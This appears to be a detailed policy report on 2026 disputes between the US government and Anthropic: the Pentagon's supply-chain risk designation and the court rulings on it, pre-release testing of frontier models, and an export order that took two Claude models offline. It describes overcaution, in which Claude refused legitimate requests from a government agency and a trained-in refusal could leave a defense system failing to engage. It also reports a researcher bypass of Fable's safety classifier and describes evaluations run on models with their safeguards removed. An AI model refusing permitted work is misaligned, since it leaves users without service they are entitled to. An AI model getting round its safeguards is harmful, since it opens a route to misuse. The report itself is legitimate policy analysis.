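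Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the government did not have that latitude here, because Hegseth had also forbidden private companies to deal with one another, which no ordinary customer can do. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test. At the hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

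Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. It had damaged Anthropic's reputation by calling it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had held that the Pentagon needed to give notice before putting Hesai, a Chinese company, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", and Lin saw no reason to treat Anthropic worse. Officials may act first and explain later in an emergency, for example to freeze a terrorist group's money before it disappears, but she found no such urgency here. Advance notice would have let Anthropic correct a mistake in Michael's memo, which relied on his false belief that the company could reach into a model already running on the Pentagon's systems.

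The administrative law findings concerned the statute and the way Hegseth had used it. The government conceded that no law let him forbid military contractors all business with Anthropic, though it would not agree to an order blocking that ban. Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert tampering, which does not describe a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps:

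- He wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
- Six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires.
- Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and he finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

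The stated reasons also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of tampered updates. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. She also ruled against the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies for ordering an end to their use of Claude, but not against five other agencies, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

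Anthropic failed on one of its five claims, that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin said the company had cited a few procurement statutes in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The ruling therefore depends on the motive for his order and on the lack of notice. A president might still be able to order agencies to drop a vendor for a neutral reason.

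Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The Pentagon could still end its contracts lawfully, choose other suppliers and continue replacing Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, still objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the vendor of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses of it (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

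### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to that concern from the beginning. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). This second designation therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction blocked the first. The Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June, and Anthropic filed another petition to protect its position (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). The court combined the two petitions.

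On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

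Much of the case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the preceding words limit the phrase to malicious manipulation, and Hegseth had made no finding of malice. The majority gave "manipulate" the neutral sense of "arrange, operate, or control", which makes the supplier's motive irrelevant. Anthropic quoted that definition in its later petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under this reading, almost any AI developer could meet the definition, because training a model arranges how it behaves. The main remaining question is whether the secretary reasonably thinks the developer's control is dangerous.

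The majority relied on two incidents to show that it was. In one, Claude refused requests from researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the other, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin had considered what seem to be the same two incidents and given them little weight, because Anthropic had fixed the health agency's problem and, in the record before her, the second incident was only a question from one executive.

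Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its contract limits into Claude and was prepared to do so. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using the model might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk). If a limit is only in the contract, the software still works when a soldier violates it, and the company can complain afterwards. If the limit is trained into the model, it takes effect during the mission, and the soldier may discover it only when the model refuses. When the system is needed to stop an incoming missile, a refusal is as bad as a malfunction.

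That is a reasonable worry about any language model, since training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse some legitimate ones. It is less clear that the evidence supported singling out Anthropic. The two limits on Claude Gov were only in the contract, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with a deployed model. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply altered updates. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and its tests can reveal many unwanted refusals, although no tests will cover every situation in a war.

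The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the company had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the two. In its view, Hegseth excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential. On due process, the majority pointed to the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute, and noted that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterwards. It said any procedural errors were harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

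Henderson dissented. She thought FASCSA, like § 3252, requires malicious intent, and that Congress wrote it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

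### Where the rulings conflict

Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit accepted Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive and did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had none. The D.C. Circuit held that the newer statute, § 4713, has no such requirement. Officials can obey both courts' orders, because Lin blocked Trump's order to the whole government, Hegseth's ban on private dealings and the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit upheld only the Pentagon's power to exclude Anthropic under § 4713.

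The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. He signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiation, yet Lin saw retaliation for speech and the D.C. Circuit majority saw a failed contract. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses". This supports the majority, because the threat depended on the contract and came before Amodei's public refusal. But a buyer who only wants a different product can cancel the order. A refused contract term does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to give up Claude, or why a missile manufacturer could not use it for payroll. Lin considered those wider measures together with the designation, and they are her strongest evidence of a wish to punish. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

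The two courts also disagree about urgency. The majority thought the approaching war justified skipping advance notice. Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon could decline any new model and had found nothing wrong with the one it was running. Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

### The request for a rehearing

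On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice requirements, that the ruling contradicted the circuit's own due process precedents, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. Anthropic has said that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

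Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before doing the review, and that labs cannot keep their safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can bring a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also backed the company (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

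The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek). Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the D.C. Circuit would probably take this one. Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote. If it declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

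The California case is also unfinished. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August judgment.

### What contractors and labs have to do now

A defence contractor can do business with Anthropic again, but may have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that a contractor whose contract includes the standard FASCSA clauses may have to find out where it uses Anthropic products in government work, report this, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to. Lawyers will have to judge case by case whether that covers office tasks such as billing. By 19 October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which Steptoe says it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.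 The Pentagon had also suggested banning Claude from certain systems even when a contractor is not using them for a government contract, which may go beyond what the law allows. Civilian agencies are free to buy Claude, and Lin's ruling stops them from enforcing Trump's order.

For other labs, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters more than the order. OpenAI controls the filters on its military models, so it meets the "manipulate" part of the definition, as the majority reads it, at least as well as Anthropic does. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has the Pentagon's agreement to its arrangement, but a later secretary could withdraw that agreement and cite the same filters as a risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the reasoning would also reach a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection.

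The secretary still needs a reasonable basis for calling a supplier dangerous, so the ruling does not make every filter grounds for exclusion. A lab could reduce the risk of exclusion by telling the Pentagon what its model will refuse and letting officials test it under realistic conditions, which would address the complaint about unpredictability. This would not help a lab whose limits the Pentagon understands but does not want. Such a lab can remove the limits from the model it sells to the military, or keep them and risk losing its other Pentagon work.

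## Government testing of models before release

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to loosen the restrictions on its models, other officials in the administration decided that the company's newest model was too dangerous to distribute freely. By May 2026 the White House was preparing to ask the leading labs for access to their strongest models before releasing them to customers. It made participation voluntary and has kept most of the terms secret.

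Federal staff had been testing models since the Biden administration. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Trump kept the institute, and the two agreements stayed in force. In 2025 his Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the office's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and asked it to look for vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported.

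### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not put it on general sale, fearing that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Anthropic gave access to the US government and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to a small group of technology companies and financial institutions whose software much of the internet depends on. The aim was to let defenders find the flaws before attackers did.

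Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that by 17 April she was planning to meet Dario Amodei. Seven weeks earlier, Trump had ordered every agency to drop the company's products.

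The White House also began to control who could use the model. Kahn cites press reports that it blocked Anthropic from expanding the Glasswing group on national security grounds, and calls this an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. Tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable, but the government did not scrutinise the expansion of OpenAI's restricted-access programme in the same way. Mythos came first and was somewhat stronger, which may explain the difference. But no published rule set out when a model needed permission, so outsiders could not check whether officials were treating the two companies alike.

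Officials disagreed about what should replace this improvisation. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was considering a formal review of new models, and some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to have the power to block their release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a process like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and Wiles rebuked him on social media. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves.

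### What CAISI does

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. It said it had renegotiated the two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit the administration's priorities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, published the announcement as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

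Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, such as break into a network. A refusal from the ordinary version would show only that the safeguards worked in that test. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. CAISI can also test a model after release.

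A bad test result does not oblige anyone to act, and CAISI cannot delay a release. NIST describes the purpose of the testing as sharing information, encouraging "voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about what AI can do. CAISI has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary can redirect it without asking Congress. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

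CAISI's resources are small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that the British institute's budget is nearly six times as large as CAISI's and reports that it has more than three times the staff.

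CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, who was out after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Conflict of interest would be a good reason to keep a recent lab employee away from tests of that lab's models, but if the Post is right, officials objected to Burns's connection to the one company the administration was fighting in court.

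His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

### The order Trump dropped and the order he signed

Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing at a ceremony with technology executives on 21 May, but he called it off about three hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had all spoken to him against the order. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build advanced models. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That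 Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions another explanation, from Politico, that too few chief executives could come to the ceremony.

Sacks feared that a voluntary review would work as a licence in practice, because no lab would dare skip it, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. He also thought it would slow American releases and help China. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the order.

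Others in the industry had narrower complaints. One source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead on software vulnerabilities when two other agencies normally do that work. The same source wondered whether a lab that had promised the American government an early look could still let allied governments run their own tests. By contrast, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to require testing and approval of models before release. The next day, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported government testing before release.

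Trump signed a revised version privately on 2 June. A comparison of the draft that Gizmodo published with the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, turns up very few differences. Both set up the same procedure:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a model can hack.
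- The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, and may then give the government access to it.
- The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The draft order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order shortened this to up to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which also notes that the signed version adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. A lab that shares a model with banks for a month after the government's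 review, before selling it widely, could spend two months on the whole process.

Participation was voluntary in both versions, and both include a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks worried about licensing even though the text already disclaimed it. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks "won the battle" over the delay but "lost the war".

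The disclaimer only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the testing section. The order leaves intact any powers agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of these, export control, against two Anthropic models. Sacks was right that a lab might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review, though the pressure came from a power that existed before the order.

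### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, the working rules for sharing a model. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day staff went through the framework with invited companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, and the White House indicated it did not plan to publish the text. The order classifies the hacking benchmarks and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

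Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the briefings and described them to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It defines neither term clearly. Each model stays in a high-security environment for 30 days, during which few employees may use it and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the government conduct the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models.

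Excluding open models, which anyone can download and modify, is hard to justify on security grounds. If a danger emerges, a company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters, but it cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have copied, so early government access is more useful for open models. A practical reason to leave them out is that the strongest ones are Chinese and their makers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA, but American open models could have been included.

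Smaller labs that were not at the meeting did not know what rules they might be volunteering to follow, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that they would therefore stay out of the reviews. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, also objected, writing, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

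On 9 September those two organisations and 26 others asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns against regulation, to Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer advocate. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that the reviews could lead officials to restrict what the public may use, and that Congress was writing its own rules without being able to read the administration's. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

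The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Neither the official text nor the results of any review under it appear to have come out since.

CAISI's work has also become less public. In May the Commerce Department removed the web page about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he pointed out that CAISI's reports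 had exposed security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. The pause therefore also deprived the administration of a public argument against Chinese models.

The Associated Press found in November that the pause had not ended. The administration had renamed the office again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials there would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the center more money and influence.

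### Whether testing should be voluntary and secret

Some secrecy about these tests is justified. If the NSA published its hacking tests, labs could train models to score well on them, or to score just below the threshold. Publishing a list of weaknesses a model found in bank software would help criminals until the banks fixed them. Labs also risk exposing their own secrets when they hand over an unreleased model without its filters, and may share less if they expect the details to reach the press.

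Voluntary review is also quicker to set up than a law and costs companies less. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, written after Trump dropped the draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) acknowledged that even a voluntary 90-day window would put a participating lab behind one that skipped it. They also doubted whether CAISI could keep up, citing a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. They supported the order anyway because they thought the real alternative was government access through back channels, on terms invented for each case. The White House's handling of Mythos supports their view. But a framework that outsiders cannot read fixes only part of the problem, because the few companies involved may now know the terms while others still have to guess.

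A bank that wants to repair its systems before hackers get a new model needs an early warning, which a cooperative lab can give without any law. But if testers found that a model could run a serious attack that nobody could patch against in 30 days, the order would give them no power to stop its release. The order's benchmarks also measure only hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model "covered", although CAISI might examine it under its own agreements.

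The public cannot tell whether a lab submitted a model, what the testers found, whether the company fixed it, or whether officials apply the threshold evenly. This matters because the government helps choose which companies get the strongest hacking tools early, and companies left out may be less prepared for an attack, as Frazier and Rozenshtein note. Publishing a list of the models reviewed and a short account of what changed would not reveal any test questions.

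On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a House bill that would make the reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. A lab could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The 30-day period and the choice of the NSA as reviewer come from the voluntary scheme, which Sacks had predicted someone would make mandatory.

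## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government withdrew Lutnick's order 18 days later, after the company had built a new filter and promised closer cooperation.

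### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on Fable's protections in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

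Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release, which would mean officials changed their minds within three days.

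Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic took both models offline within hours but kept its older ones running.

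### How an export rule reached every customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act. New controls that apply to a whole industry normally go through public notice and comment. The bureau can avoid that delay by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world. The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but those usually concern specific Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains.

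Lutnick cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach "military-intelligence" users in countries of concern such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

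The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person here is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Releasing the technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore counts as an export to India, even if she works for Anthropic.

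Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Location would not have settled the matter, because the ban covered a foreign student in Ohio but not an American tourist in Paris. With penalties threatened from the first evening, the only safe course was to cut off all users, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not mentioned.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a request and receives an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

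Commerce has two possible answers. The first is that access could let a foreign lab extract some of the technology through distillation, which involves sending a model many questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this answer unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

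The other answer concerns what the model writes. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and output that helps build a cyberweapon might qualify. This is the stronger theory, but it supports a ban on dangerous outputs rather than on all use by foreigners. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous outputs, which the two sides disputed.

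No court settled the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the statute, but the government lifted the order a week later, leaving little for a judge to strike down. Anthropic also had a reason to end the standoff quickly, because it had confidentially filed to go public. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the listing.

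On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, what would get the order lifted, and whether the department had followed the interagency process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). His explanation does not settle whether the emerging-technology section, which Lutnick had also cited, required more.

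### The dispute over the danger

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguard. Amazon and the government were in contact about it before the order, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part, according to a source in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. David Sacks wrote that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. In his letter, Lutnick cited a different concern, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. The two reasons are compatible if officials feared that a foreign service would use the same technique.

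Anthropic replied on the night of the order that it had seen only a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such evidence, and said the same standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also complained that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

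After reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic published more detail. In one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact Anthropic had left out of its first statement. The company then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

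This is good evidence that the particular output was harmless, but officials also had to consider what else the same technique might get past the filter. Fable is built on a model that Anthropic describes as better at hacking than all but the most skilled people, so a way around its filter matters more than it would for a weaker model. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only on harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, and that it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

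Many cybersecurity professionals agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick that had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and more than 100 by Tuesday, the latter according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a researcher at Nvidia. They mainly argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while attackers could get the same help elsewhere, including from Chinese models that American export controls do not cover.

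In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos explained that a "proof of concept" shows a flaw is real. Attackers can use it as a blueprint, but defenders also need it to know what to repair. He said only the Mythos models could turn such proofs into complete attacks without human help. This is a stronger defense of Fable than of Mythos 5, but only vetted partners had Mythos 5, and Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards.

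### The reaction in allied capitals

Allied governments cared less about the technical dispute than about how easily Washington had cut them off. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it. Reliance on the wider Mythos line was greater. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

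The order came just before the G7 summit opened in Evian, France, on 15 June. Amodei attended a lunch there with the leaders. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment, and promised more money for French AI. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies keep using the strongest American models for defence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, however, praised American moves to make companies act responsibly when they launch powerful models, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

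Other politicians treated the shutdown as proof that their countries needed AI of their own. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Britain and Singapore. But Europe has little to switch to, since its strongest lab, the French company Mistral, lags behind American labs. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubted that Europe should join an all-out race to close a gap of a few percentage points, and recommended smaller models and alliances instead.

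Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thought the talk of a "kill switch" aimed at Europe was mistaken. The order might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, he argued, but nobody had designed it as a weapon against allies (Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*). Americans lost the models too, and Lutnick's stated fear concerned China and Russia, which supports Christakis's view of the intent. But an ally whose bank or power company uses an American model to find security holes is exposed whatever the motive. Hendrix found it ironic that Trump's administration had made a vendor cut off allied governments a week after his memorandum against vendor control of government AI.

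The order also worked against the administration's plan to have other countries build on American rather than Chinese technology. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

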